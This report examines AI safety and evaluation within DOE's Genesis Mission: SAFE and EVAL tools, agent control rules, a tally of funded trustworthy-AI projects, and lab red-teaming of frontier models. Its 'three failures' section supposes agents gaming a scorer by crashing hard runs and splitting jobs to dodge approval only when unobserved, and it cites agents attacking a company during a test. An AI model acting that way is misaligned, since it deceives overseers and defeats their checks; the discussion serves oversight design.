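The pipeline also works best when the team has the whole model. Outside users normally cannot see the weights of a company's frontier model, so its dossier would contain little more than the surrounding code, the team's description and samples of behavior. An initiative to build open models for Genesis could reduce this problem, since the Department of Energy has asked contributors for open-weight models with transparent provenance and evaluation procedures.

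DOE says the group aims to build frameworks and safeguards that "guarantee safety and security across the scientific AI lifecycle", but no test can guarantee that. The pipeline looks more like a good automated review, which would find many ordinary faults early and with little effort. DOE presents the pipeline as a service to model teams and doesn't require a passing report before a model goes on the Platform.

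Corley gave the address of SAFE's code repository in May, but neither his presentation nor DOE's April slides includes a result from running the pipeline on a team's model, such as a calibration figure or a vulnerability it found. In April more than 180 people met to connect the teams' software to AmSC. One of their six live demonstrations showed EVAL's harness, and none showed SAFE's agents. The SAFE group may have kept results private, which would be normal for security flaws, but there is no public evidence yet of how many faults its agents find or miss.

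A separate project at Argonne National Laboratory addresses red teams' lack of attacks designed for science. The laboratory's *Making LLMs safer for scientific applications* describes several agents that share the work of writing security tests for language models. A quality-control agent removes duplicates and checks results across several models, and any prompt that falls short goes back with feedback for another attempt. The team has also designed a defense in several layers, one of which continuously attacks the system.

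### EVAL's harness, leaderboard and reviewers

EVAL is meant to measure whether models are robust and generalize, whether others can reproduce their results, and whether the science is valid. According to its slides, the main difficulty is that the data keep changing and the right answers are sometimes uncertain.

An evaluation starts with a benchmark, a set of tasks with data and a way of scoring. The harness, a program that runs tests in a standard way, takes the benchmark and a model or agent, keeps logs, and produces performance metrics and an error analysis. The metrics include accuracy, precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the model flags). The error analysis looks for odd responses, failures on rare cases, and violated constraints, such as a predicted flow that creates mass from nothing. The results then go to charts, subject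 experts for review, a leaderboard, and the group for self-improving models.

EVAL describes its future role as a "peer reviewer", which would "ultimately" include human experts. "Ultimately" suggests that expert review was still a plan in April. Expert review is probably the most valuable part of the design, because a materials scientist can see that a predicted compound is absurd even when no metric would catch it. It will also be the hardest part to scale to several hundred projects.

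BPSW, the best-practices team, runs the leaderboard with EVAL and AmSC. The leaderboard was one of the first ModCon tools on AmSC, and it compares models on tasks that the model teams consider important. These include SciCode and CritPt, which test language models on scientific coding and physics, and tests for surrogate models, agents and dividing images into regions. In the April demonstration, the harness scored models using AmSC's computers and data catalog. Corley reported this as proof that the system worked from end to end, but he gave no scores.

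The leaderboard's managers also want to grade the benchmarks. Each benchmark needs a defined software environment, a precise problem statement, well-documented data, metrics, a reference solution and documentation. These requirements follow the format of MLCommons, an industry and academic group that sets standard tests for machine learning. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) gives one reasoning test an average rating of 4.83 and one classification test 3.17. Such ratings help users avoid sloppy tests, but a benchmark can meet all six requirements and still measure the wrong thing.

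The Department of Energy's April fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, promises open tools to test each model's robustness, generalizability, scientific validity and safety. The same section, "Evaluation and Assurance", first promises methods to assess "impact and productivity gains", which are closer to the "AI advantage" that the department asks teams in the research competition to measure.

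By May, BPSW had also assembled more than 350 model cards and agent cards. A card is a short document recording what a system does, how its developers evaluated it, and its known limitations. Cards make it easier to find an untested model if developers fill them in honestly. At that time the software could extract a card's contents automatically, but nobody had yet connected it to the catalog.

### What the model teams asked for

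BPSW asked each model team for up to five research needs and combined the answers. Five teams named adversarial evaluation, which ranked third behind surrogate models (seven teams) and code development (also five). Optimization followed with four teams, then data sharing and hypothesis generation with two each.

This is encouraging for people who want more assurance work, because scientists with no particular duty to think about AI safety put a kind of testing near the top. But DOE warned that the ranking came from a small subset of teams and expected it to change. The slides also don't define "adversarial evaluation." The list fed into BPSW's effort to find tasks that AI could speed up, so some teams may have wanted an AI to challenge their hypotheses or designs rather than a way to attack their own AI systems.

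BPSW also aims to identify where AI models fail, for example in multi-agent systems that generate hypotheses, and to define research to fix those failures. By April it had collected 144 descriptions of laboratory workflows, which would be a good starting point for such a study. Its early catalog of common patterns includes teams using a language model as a judge to validate outputs. This takes little effort, but a judge trained on similar data may miss the same errors as the model it is judging.

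### What "self-improving" means here

Argonne describes ModCon as building and deploying "self-improving AI models". ModCon's software, APEIRON, detects when a model's predictions have begun to drift away from new data and then starts retraining the model on that data. People still choose the model's purpose, and the retrained model does the same job as before. This is much more modest than the self-improvement discussed in debates about advanced AI, in which an AI system designs a more capable successor, which then designs another.

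Scientific instruments need this because their behavior changes. A particle accelerator shifts as its parts warm up or operators adjust it, so a model that fitted the machine in March may fit it badly in June. In *LUME Ecosystem Updates*, Miskovich, Roussel and colleagues (2026) tested APEIRON on a surrogate model of an X-ray laser at SLAC, a DOE laboratory in California, using historical data fed in sequence. APEIRON tracked the mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between prediction and measurement), flagged the drift, and retrained the model to match the data again after the machine's operating regime changed.

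This was a replay of old data, and the team was still improving the accuracy of the laser model itself. Unlike a one-time test, drift detection keeps checking the model after deployment. But if a sensor fails and starts reading 10 percent high, the monitor will report drift, and automatic retraining would teach the model to reproduce the sensor's error. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the machine or only the measurement has changed. Retraining also makes the previous evaluation out of date, so EVAL would have to test the model again, preferably on cases that the retraining did not use.

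### Rules for agents

Agents need different safeguards from surrogate models because they can delete files, spend money and move equipment. DOE's most detailed advice on this is *AI Security and Safety*, a guide for Genesis teams. It begins with nine questions that a team should answer before connecting an AI system to data or tools, then lists 12 minimum rules. The guide is advisory, is published on a site for educational resources, and does not replace each laboratory's own security requirements.

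The guide's central principle is that the model must not control its own limits. An instruction such as "never delete files" is not an access control, so the operating system or database has to block the deletion. Teams should cap the agent's time, spending, computing jobs and retries, and stop it when it reaches any cap, without asking it whether to continue. They also need an "external kill path", a way to end the process or cancel its credentials without relying on the agent. If an agent can change an instrument's settings, the emergency stops must sit in hardware or control logic that it cannot alter.

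According to the guide, agreement between two models does not establish that either is correct, because they can share the same errors. A red-team tool does not certify a system, and a human approval button is poor protection if it doesn't show the exact action. The guide says that before sharing an agent, a team should test at least that it cannot reach another project's data, call unauthorized tools, or be steered by instructions hidden in a web page or file. The team should repeat the tests after any material change.

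Argonne National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026), a set of training slides from July, includes recommendations from a Genesis working meeting on agents. The recommendations divide agent work into four levels.

| Level | Kind of work | Examples of minimum controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Literature searches, coding help | Activity logs, cost cap, list of allowed tools |
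| 2 | Supervised analysis or simulation campaigns | Review of the plan, approval for costly steps |
| 3 | Repeated, validated workflows | Fixed software versions, regression tests |
| 4 | Work with instruments or safety-relevant systems | Fixed protocol, fewest possible permissions, independent monitoring, kill switch |

The slides recommend raising an agent's level only when its record supports it. They also propose an Agent Run Record, which would store the agent's plan, tool calls, errors, and every human intervention. Evaluators would judge both the answer and how the agent reached it, including whether it recovered from a failure without hiding changed assumptions. These are recommendations from a meeting, and the slides call a shared memory for agents, not evaluation, the Platform's most urgent need.

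### Three failures, and the checks that would find them

The following cases use invented numbers. They show what the tools could do if they worked as their designers describe them.

Suppose a surrogate model predicts the peak temperature in a reactor's fuel and gives a 90 percent interval with each prediction. Its developers test it on 1,000 cases like those in its training data, and the interval contains the true temperature in 902 of them. In 100 cases with slower coolant flow than any in the training data, the interval contains the true temperature in only 61. If the intervals were sound, the count would be about 90, give or take 3, so chance can't explain the gap.

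Whether anyone notices the problem depends on how the team reports the results. Pooling the two groups gives 963 out of 1,100, or 87.5 percent, which looks like mild overconfidence. SAFE's uncertainty agent would find the problem if the team had included the slow-flow cases with their true answers, but it would report a well-calibrated model if the team had supplied only familiar cases. EVAL's analysis of rare cases should also find it, and an expert reviewer might ask about slow flow straight away. The drift monitor would detect the problem only after the reactor had begun running at slow flow. Once the developers know, they can apply the conformal method to the 100 new cases and extend the intervals by the 91st smallest error. That would repair the intervals for similar flows, but not for even less familiar conditions.

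The second failure involves an agent that tunes a simulation code. Its score is the average error over 100 test problems, but the score leaves out any run that crashes. With sensible settings, all 100 runs finish with an average error of 8 percent. The agent finds settings that make the code crash on the 30 hardest problems and solve the other 70 with an average error of 3 percent. This puts the agent at the top of the leaderboard, even though its code is worse for most purposes.

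In this case the score is correct as defined, so the performance metrics would miss the problem. An exact replay of the run would miss it too, because it would crash on the same 30 problems and produce the same 3 percent. The uncertainty agent would have nothing to correct. The logs would show the problem at once if somebody compared the number of problems attempted with the number finished. Comparing the results with the reference solution on all 100 problems would also reveal it, and counting each crash as a failure would remove the incentive. An agent doesn't need bad intentions to do this, since ordinary optimization will find such a gap. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that agents which had attacked an outside company during a test seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

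The third failure is harder to catch. Suppose an agent must ask for approval before it submits a large computing job. It asks every time in 1,000 test runs, but during real work it sometimes splits a large job into small ones that need no approval. It does this only when nothing in its instructions or surroundings resembles a test.

If a system has no failures in 1,000 runs, its failure rate is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only under conditions like those of the test. The surrogate model failed for a similar reason, because its familiar cases did not represent the unfamiliar ones, but its developers could collect slow-flow cases. Here, every case collected in the harness comes from the wrong population, so another 10,000 runs would make the estimate more precise without making it apply outside the harness.

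| Check | Overconfident surrogate | Flawed metric | Different behavior under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE uncertainty agent | Yes, if it receives unfamiliar cases with true answers | No | No |
| SAFE red-team agents | Possibly | Only if they attack the metric | Unlikely |
| SAFE explainability agent | Might give a clue | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| EVAL scores and leaderboard | Only if they separate the unfamiliar cases | No | No |
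| EVAL error analysis and expert review | Yes | Yes, if someone reads the logs | No |
| Drift monitor | Yes, but after deployment | No | No |
| Records of live runs | Only if someone compares predictions with measurements | Yes | Possibly |
| Limits outside the model | No | No | Limit the damage without detecting the cause |

The last two entries are the most useful for the third failure. A scheduler that caps an agent's total computing time per day would block the split jobs however the agent behaved in its tests. An evaluator could detect the splitting by comparing Run Records from live work with the test logs. Evaluators could also use the records to replay real tasks in the harness, making tests harder to tell apart from live work. SAFE's explainability agent, as DOE describes it, works from given inputs and outputs, so it would mostly explain the tested agent's good behavior. Finding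 a hidden difference would probably require methods that look inside the model, which some laboratory scientists study separately.

### Do scientific models need more than this?

Many of the people who build these systems could reply that the third failure has little to do with them. A surrogate model takes in numbers and returns numbers. It has no tools or instructions and, like a physics code, cannot act differently in a test. Its developers can usually compute the true answer for at least some cases. Calibration tests, drift monitoring and review by a physicist are the right tools for such a model, and SAFE and EVAL are building tools of roughly this kind. The survey of model teams supports this view, since surrogates were their most common need.

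That is a good reply for surrogates, but the Platform also uses agents, which featured in four of the six April demonstrations. In one, an agent moved a scientific program from a supercomputer at Oak Ridge to one at Argonne, fixed six errors and ran a training job in 55 minutes without human intervention. In another, researchers used plain language to start chemistry calculations on a machine in Berkeley. ModCon's agent group is designing software to coordinate thousands of language models and agents at once. Many of these agents rely on commercial general-purpose models and will inherit their faults. Only the companies' own testing examines the internals of those models in depth.

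ModCon has begun to respond. *Agents and the Genesis Mission*, a set of draft slides on agent software, has one line saying that SAFE is working on safety in agent applications, and it describes the whole effort as "very much a work in progress". Some of the problems it will meet are ordinary. Corley's list of gaps to close before October includes agents sometimes mistaking a stalled computing job for a running one, which a reliable status signal from the computer would fix without any theory of misalignment.

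The four-level scheme offers more protection for riskier work. At the highest level, an agent near a physical instrument would follow a fixed protocol, have few permissions and be watched by a separate monitor, so safety would not depend on how the agent behaved when unobserved. The middle levels rely more on the agent's track record, which could be very good even if the agent behaved well only in evaluations.

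## How much of the research funded since December 2025 is about trustworthy AI?

SAFE and EVAL mostly turn existing methods into tools that other teams can use. New methods have to come from research projects, and the Genesis Mission's largest group of these came from the competition DOE opened in March 2026. Judging by their titles, nine of the 278 projects DOE selected in July are about the trustworthiness of an AI system. These nine are about 3 percent of the projects and will probably receive about 2 percent of the money.

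### How the competition works

The Department of Energy divides each of the 21 topics in its request for applications (RFA) into narrower focus areas, and a Phase I team must pick exactly one focus area. The 17 challenge topics range from manufacturing and biotechnology to the electric grid and underground energy resources. The four cross-cutting topics, Topics 18 to 21, are writing code for supercomputers, AI for scientific reasoning, cybersecurity for AI-driven science, and AI models of fluid flow.

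According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), Phase I teams get at most $750,000 for nine months, and Phase II teams get roughly $6 million to $15 million for three years. Six months into Phase I, DOE decides whether each project is eligible to advance. It expects only a small fraction of teams to win Phase II awards, and the other projects will end. Teams that thought they had already met the Phase I goals could apply directly for Phase II.

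A Phase I team must include partners from at least two of three groups: DOE laboratories and research facilities, companies, and universities or nonprofits. A university therefore can't win an award alone, and a laboratory that doesn't lead a project may still do much of the work.

By the Department of Energy's count, universities lead 168 of the 278 selected projects, laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories take part in at least one project. DOE has selected the projects for negotiation and can still cancel any of them before it issues money.

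### What applicants must show

Phase I teams must measure the "AI advantage" of their approach. The RFA gives no formula for this but lists acceptable evidence, including better predictions, faster discovery, closer links between data and experiments, improved experimental procedures, and measurements of how performance grows with more data or computing power. Teams may also propose their own measures. DOE should be able to judge from the result whether the approach could become a "transformative scientific capability" that deserves more money.

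A team could propose calibration or failure rates as its measure, but the general instructions don't require it to. This matters because time spent checking an AI system counts against the advantage.

Suppose a team wants to find good alloys among 1,000 candidates, and simulating one takes 10 hours of computing. Simulating them all would take 10,000 hours. The team simulates 200, trains a surrogate model on the results, uses it to rank the other 800, and simulates the 50 it ranks highest. That takes 2,500 hours, so the team can report a fourfold speedup.

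Now suppose that 20 of those 800 alloys are good and the surrogate's top 50 contains only 12 of them. The speedup is still four, and nobody knows about the eight good alloys among the 750 that the team rejected. To look for them, the team could simulate 100 of the rejected alloys at random. This would have about a two in three chance of turning up even one of the eight, and it would reduce the speedup from 4 to about 2.9. A careful team would thus report a smaller AI advantage than a careless one with the same model, unless reviewers gave credit for the check. (The numbers are invented, but any check that uses computing time has this effect.)

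### What the RFA asks for on trust

Topic 20, "Cybersecurity for AI-driven Science Workflows", addresses the concern that attackers could steal scientific AI models, disrupt research, or manipulate results to support false conclusions. Attackers may exploit weaknesses in the training data or in the model itself, which ordinary security software doesn't check. DOE proposes "AI for securing AI", meaning AI systems that monitor, evaluate and defend other AI models.

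The topic has three focus areas.

- 20-A asks for tools that probe scientific models for weaknesses without human direction, measure how well the models resist attack, and then strengthen them. Teams must use benchmarks to show both that the tools work and what they cost in accuracy.
- 20-B asks for ways to verify where data came from and to detect tampering in very large datasets. The tools must be efficient enough for supercomputers that process data at high speed.
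- 20-C asks for systems that watch a model during training or use, detect an attack while it is happening, and limit the damage.

The RFA lists three kinds of attack. In an evasion attack, someone alters the inputs to a finished model so that it gives a wrong answer. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the training data. In a backdoor attack, someone trains a model to work normally until its input contains a particular trigger, which sets off a hidden behavior.

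Two focus areas elsewhere in the RFA have "trustworthy" in their titles. 18-E calls for AI coding tools with guarantees of numerical correctness, reproducible results, provenance tracking, interpretable diagnostics and uncertainty estimates because, according to the RFA, commercial coding tools lack the trustworthiness that scientific software needs. 19-A calls for models with "provably-enhanced" abilities in mathematics and symbolic reasoning. Mathematics suits this work because a computer can check a proof step by step, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

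Only one DOE program, Advanced Scientific Computing Research, sponsors these five focus areas, while most of the 17 challenges have several sponsors. If that program's budget or priorities changed, no other office would have a stated interest in the trust topics.

### Sorting the 278 projects

The Department of Energy (2026) listed each selected project's title, lead scientist and lead institution, but no abstracts, focus areas or dollar amounts. The department released little else, as MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* noted, though some laboratories and universities announced their own awards.

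By a strict count, nine projects are about trustworthy AI. This count includes a project only if its title shows that it studies the reliability, security or checking of an AI system. It leaves out projects that apply AI to other problems, even if the researchers promise to do so safely. Brookhaven's project on digital twins for "robust operation" of particle accelerators doesn't count, because "robust" describes the accelerators' operation. A University of Nevada, Reno, project on safety cases doesn't count either, because the safety cases are for nuclear waste repositories.

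| Project | Lead institution | Closest focus area |
|---|---|---|
| PARSE: robustness of scientific AI workflows against attack | University of Arizona | 20-A |
| Robustness and resilience of AI models in power grids | University of Arkansas | 20-A |
| Robustness of AI models in battery management | University of North Dakota | 20-A |
| SPOTTER-AI: tracing threats to Genesis workflows | Argonne | 20-B |
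| Physics-aware guardrails for AI-driven workflows | Old Dominion University | 20-C |
| Defense of workflows run by AI agents | North Carolina State University | 20-C |
| Trust and resilience for EPICS workflows | University of Texas at Arlington | 20-C |
| STRATOS: security and trust for time-critical science | University of Hawaii | 20-C |
| CASCADE: assurance for AI-enabled scientific computing | University of North Carolina at Charlotte | 18-E |

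The last column is an inference from the wording of the titles. If it is right, eight of the nine projects are about security against attackers. Only CASCADE seems to concern errors that an AI system makes when nobody is attacking it. None of the nine titles mentions interpretability or uncertainty.

Argonne leads one of the nine projects, and no other laboratory leads any of them. Laboratories lead 31 percent of all the projects, so one might expect them to lead two or three of the nine. A random draw would produce one or none about one time in six, so the gap is weak evidence that laboratories avoided the subject. Under the RFA's team rules, every university on the list also has a laboratory or a company as a partner.

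The pattern is still surprising at particular laboratories. The head of SAFE comes from PNNL, which leads 16 of the selected projects, more than any other laboratory. Oak Ridge, which has its Center for AI Security Research, leads nine. Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, which have long experience of validating simulations, together lead 23. None of these 48 projects has a title that passes the rule. Each laboratory could lead only one application in each focus area, but that still allowed each of them to lead three under Topic 20. NNSA's separate mechanism for security challenges may support some relevant work at the weapons laboratories that isn't on this list.

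### What the nine projects would do

Without abstracts, the best guide to these projects is their titles and the focus areas they seem to address. Four projects show the range.

The Arkansas project on power grids repeats the wording of 20-A almost exactly, so it probably builds tools that attack grid models and then strengthen them. A simple model might forecast a city's electricity demand in megawatts by adding up 50 sensor readings, each multiplied by 2. An attacker who raised every reading by 0.1 would raise the forecast by 50 × 2 × 0.1 = 10 megawatts, although no single reading would look wrong. In general, if the model multiplies reading i by a weight wᵢ and the attacker can change each reading by at most ε, the largest shift in the forecast is ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

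The usual way to strengthen a model is to train it on the worst inputs an attacker could produce. Developers choose the parameters θ that minimize the average of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), taken over all changes δ with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where x is the true input, y the right answer, f_θ the model and L its error. In the example, this would favor smaller weights. But a model with smaller weights also reacts less to real changes in its sensors, so its ordinary forecasts may get worse. This is the trade-off between robustness and accuracy that 20-A tells teams to measure.

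Old Dominion's "physics-aware guardrails" probably check whether an AI system's inputs or outputs obey known physical laws. For example, the electric current flowing into a junction must equal the current flowing out. If the sensors report 110 amperes in and 100 out, either a sensor has failed or someone has tampered with the data. Such a check is fast enough to run continuously and needs no examples of past attacks. But an attacker who knows the law can pass the check by changing both readings to 110.

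SPOTTER-AI, the Argonne project, uses provenance to trace threats and attribute them. If a model that predicts the strength of metals began to give poor results, records of which dataset version went into each training run would let investigators find the file that changed and the account that changed it. A common method is to store a short digital fingerprint of each file and check the file against it later. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered the file since the fingerprint was recorded, but not that the data were correct at that time.

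CASCADE promises "composable assurance", which suggests a way to combine evidence about the parts of a workflow into a conclusion about the whole. Multi-step workflows need this because errors accumulate across steps. If an AI workflow has five steps, each is right 98 percent of the time, errors at different steps are independent, and any error ruins the result, the whole workflow is right only about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). But if the same language model performs all five steps, its errors may be related, and evaluators would have to test the complete workflow as well as the parts. The title also mentions "agentic error governance", which may mean that AI agents look for errors and correct them. If so, the team will need to establish how often the agents miss one.

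Under the RFA, teams are expected to share their software, data and models through the Platform when practical. A good tool from one of these projects could therefore reach hundreds of other teams, so it could be much more valuable than its cost suggests.

### Looser rules

Four more titles are borderline. Purdue's "Source Inversion," a provenance module for scientific foundation models, would count if its main purpose is to check the models. GATEKEEPER, at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, uses AI to manage secure computing systems that have no connection to outside networks, so its focus seems to be the security of those systems rather than of the AI. SHIELD, at Texas A&M, combines security and human review with AI for licensing advanced reactors. A Johns Hopkins project develops "verifiable" AI agents, but uses them to cool data centers.

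Another four titles describe engineering projects that involve some form of safety or verification. They cover verified physics code, a "cyber assured" digital twin for small reactors, "safe AI" for grid operations, and two-armed robots that handle laboratory tools safely.

Finally, eight titles mention uncertainty or interpretability in pursuit of a scientific goal. Sandia's Jacqueline Chen leads work on a foundation model for fluid flows "with uncertainty quantification". A Livermore project aims to make "uncertainty-aware" estimates about the universe from Rubin Observatory data, and Auburn University is developing an interpretable model of how metal structures wear out. In two of the eight, the uncertainty is in the subject being studied, not in the AI. Florida State University plans to use AI to study uncertainties in how neutrinos interact, and Arizona State University's project concerns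 a power grid that faces uncertain conditions.

| Projects included | Number | Share of 278 | Cost at Phase I rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's trustworthiness is the subject | 9 | 3.2% | $4.5–6.75 million |
| Also the four close calls | 13 | 4.7% | $6.5–9.75 million |
| Also the four with built-in safety or verification | 17 | 6.1% | $8.5–12.75 million |
| Also the eight on uncertainty or interpretability in science | 25 | 9.0% | $12.5–18.75 million |

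A reasonable objection to the strict rule is that an engineer who relies on a model of fluid flow needs good error estimates, and the team that builds the model is well placed to provide them. On this view, the eight scientific projects are doing assurance where it is most useful. Several focus areas explicitly call for this kind of work, including rigorous characterization of uncertainty in grid-planning models and tools whose recommendations grid operators can understand and validate.

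The difference appears when the two goals conflict. A team with a cloud model to deliver will probably stop working on its error estimates once they are good enough for clouds, and its reviewers will judge the cloud predictions. A team whose subject is error estimation has to ask when its method fails, and what it learns can help people who work on fluids or metals. The Mission needs both kinds of work, and the 3 percent and the 9 percent measure different things. Even by the larger figure, about 10 in every 11 titles don't mention whether the AI can be trusted.

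### How reliable is a count of titles?

A project's title can understate or overstate its work on trustworthy AI. A project named for a new alloy may spend a third of its budget on validation, while one with "trust" in its name may mostly produce software for moving data. Because the category is so small, a few errors can change the count substantially: if only 2 percent of the other 269 projects were about trustworthiness, it would rise from nine to about 14.

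The count also doesn't explain why there are so few. Black Engineer's *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements* relays a DOE post reporting more than 5,000 submissions to the first call. That suggests a success rate of about 1 in 18, though the true rate may be higher because members of one team could each submit an application for the same project. Without a breakdown by topic, the nine could reflect few applications to Topic 20 or a low success rate among many. DOE could attract more applicants by describing the topic more broadly, but if it rejected good proposals, it would need more money to fund them.

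A better method would be to have two people read and classify all the abstracts independently, then report how often they agreed. DOE could also settle most of the question by publishing the focus area and amount of each award.

### What share of the money?

DOE expected to have $293.76 million for the competition. If these nine awards are all Phase I, they will cost between $4.5 million and $6.75 million, or 1.5 to 2.3 percent of that amount.

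The assumption about Phase I is fairly safe. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) identifies the largest July selection, the $60 million Prometheus project at Idaho National Laboratory, as a Phase II award. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* (2026) reports that the number of Phase II projects reached 14 in October: Prometheus, a grid project called GridFM 2.0, and 12 new ones. GridFM 2.0 isn't on the July list, so the other 277 July projects should all be in Phase I. This is consistent with the total of 297 projects that DOE announced for the year, which equals the 278 July projects plus GridFM 2.0, the 12 new Phase II awards and six new Phase I awards.

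UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science* gives a larger total of $434 million for all 297 projects, citing a report by Science News. Subtracting $159 million for the 12 awards and $60 million for Prometheus leaves $215 million. If GridFM 2.0 costs between $6 million and $15 million, the normal range for Phase II, the 283 Phase I projects would get a little over $700,000 each on average. Nine of them would cost about $6.5 million, or 1.5 percent of the total. The $434 million is secondhand and covers several years of spending on the larger projects, but it leads to nearly the same answer.

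Trustworthy AI has a smaller share of the money than of the projects because all the large awards went to other subjects. If one trust project won a Phase II award, it could easily receive more than all nine together have now.

### The October awards

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the 12 Phase II and six Phase I projects as the last of the first-year group. None of the 12 Phase II projects is mainly about AI trustworthiness. They include a digital twin of a fusion machine, AI for designing chips that can withstand extreme conditions, a larger database of RNA structures, and an automated assistant for tuning an instrument that separates rare isotopes.

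Argonne's AI4HPC project comes closest to research on trustworthy AI. It will use AI to write, optimize and verify scientific software for supercomputers, according to ExecutiveGov. Like the software checks in PNNL's early projects, this verification covers the finished code, not the AI that wrote it.

GridFM 2.0 may also involve some assurance work. Its name suggests that it responds to the RFA's request for a foundation model of the power system, and DOE asked for a rigorous account of that model's uncertainties.

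ExecutiveGov describes each of the 12 large projects but reports only that there are six small ones. Even if all six were about trustworthiness, the strict count would rise only to 15 of 297, or 5 percent.

DOE had not ruled out a large project on AI security. In April the Department of Energy (2026) closed 12 focus areas to Phase II applications, but none was in Topic 20. The nine teams announced in July can still apply to advance, and the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) set a deadline of 17 December 2026, less than five months after the announcement. That is little time to show that a defense works, because a convincing test needs a second group to try to break it. If DOE advanced one Phase I team in 20 regardless of subject, there would be a 63 percent chance that none of the nine would advance.

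### The 37 foundational awards of December 2025

DOE made 37 "foundational AI awards" in December 2025, before the competition opened. DOE said when announcing them that the projects would curate existing data and develop refined models, so that AI systems would be "powerful yet robust, reliable, and rigorously validated for scientific applications". The intended uses include searching very large datasets, running automated laboratories, and designing new experiments and instruments.

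By the strict rule, the 37 as a group don't count, because their research is about data and models for science, and DOE describes reliability as a quality the models should have. "Rigorously validated" also describes a promised result, and the announcement sets no standard for meeting it. It doesn't require, for example, that someone outside the team do the validation or that teams test their models on conditions that differ from the training data.

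That description covers all 37 awards together, so a few could still be mainly about reliability. If AmSC and ModCon received only the $70 million reported for them, about $250 million was left for the 37 foundational awards and 14 robotics projects, or almost $5 million each on average. Two awards of that size on the reliability of AI would be worth more than all nine projects from the July list. The 2 percent estimate therefore applies only to the competition, not to everything DOE has funded for the Mission since December 2025.

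An error by an AI system that runs a laboratory can damage equipment or injure someone, but DOE's description of the 14 robotics projects doesn't mention safety. It covers automation, robotics and the control of large experiments. The teams presumably have to follow the laboratories' normal safety rules, which apply with or without a research grant.

### Is any of it about misalignment?

About 40 of the 278 titles refer to AI agents, but none refers to overseeing them, or to misalignment, deception or loss of control. Researchers will use agents to design fusion experiments, generate computer code, look for minerals, plan chemical synthesis and prepare licensing documents for nuclear waste sites. Only two of these 40 or so projects, CASCADE and the North Carolina State project, are also among the nine on trustworthiness.

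The North Carolina State team plans to use agents to defend workflows that other agents carry out. Misalignment researchers study a similar method, in which one AI system monitors another and reports suspicious actions, but the purpose here is different. The RFA tells 20-C teams to build systems that can detect attacks with "adversarial intent", such as an attempt to make a model support a false conclusion. In these attacks, a person or an outside program targets the model.

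An agent can cause the same harm without any attacker. The agent in the earlier tuning example raised its score by making the code crash on the hardest problems. A monitor that looks for signs of intrusion would have found no stolen password, poisoned file or hidden instruction. One that checks the agent's actions against what the scientists asked for might have noticed the crashes. It isn't clear from their titles whether any of the four projects closest to 20-C will build this second kind of monitor.

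"AI for securing AI" also depends on the monitor not making the same errors as the model it watches. DOE's guide for Genesis teams notes the risk of shared errors. Topic 20 requires teams in 20-A to benchmark their tools, but it doesn't call for research on whether a monitor and the system it monitors fail together.

DOE plans to hold another competition in fiscal 2027, by amending this RFA or issuing a new one, and expects to update the topics and focus areas. Topic 20 already covers monitoring, automated testing and real-time intervention. To bring misalignment within the topic's scope, DOE would mainly have to drop the condition that an attacker caused the harm.

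## Do the laboratories test frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities?

Scientists at some of the laboratories test commercial AI models to find out whether the models could help someone carry out a nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber attack. This work started before the Genesis Mission and still happens mostly outside it. In every test they have described publicly, the laboratories were trying to learn what a malicious person could get from a model, not what the model might do on its own initiative.

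### Why companies need the laboratories

An AI company can hire biologists or hackers to judge its model's answers, but it can't easily do the same for nuclear weapons because much of the information needed to check an answer is classified. An uncleared tester would not know whether a reply about weapon design was right, and the company could not keep a correct answer on its own computers for comparison. NNSA has specialists with security clearances who know the answers, and secure computers on which they may discuss them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it doesn't assess nuclear risks alone because this information is sensitive.

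Biological testing needs the laboratories for a different reason. A person can read a correct protocol and still fail to carry it out, so the best test is to watch people try. That takes a working laboratory, trained observers and an ethics board.

The nuclear danger is also easier to contain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a paper from the industry body for the largest AI developers, argues that physical barriers and mature security systems greatly reduce the risk that AI poses to nuclear materials and facilities, though it calls assessment essential. Even with excellent instruction from an AI model, a terrorist group would still lack plutonium. The barriers would do less to stop a government that already had nuclear material.

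President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, divided the testing between two departments. Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse* quotes the main passages. DOE, acting through NNSA, had to test models' "capacity to generate or exacerbate nuclear and radiological risks". NNSA also had to build systems for classified and unclassified tests, with automated questions and a way for human experts to probe a model directly. The US AI Safety Institute, then a new office at the Department of Commerce, had to test at least two models within three months for cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others.

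### TRAINS and the Commerce Department's testing center

The AI Safety Institute, housed at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce on 20 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as DOE and ten of its laboratories, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members were to share expertise and computers, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

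NIST's announcement did not name the ten laboratories, but PNNL (2024) reported that it was one of them. Its two representatives were Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who now co-leads BASE, the ModCon team that includes SAFE and EVAL. Baweja expected the taskforce to evaluate models before their release and help determine "if they could be used for harmful activities".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the TRAINS taskforce continued. When NIST updated the taskforce's founding notice in May 2026, TRAINS had members from more than ten agencies. NIST said that month that evaluators from across government regularly gave CAISI feedback through the taskforce.

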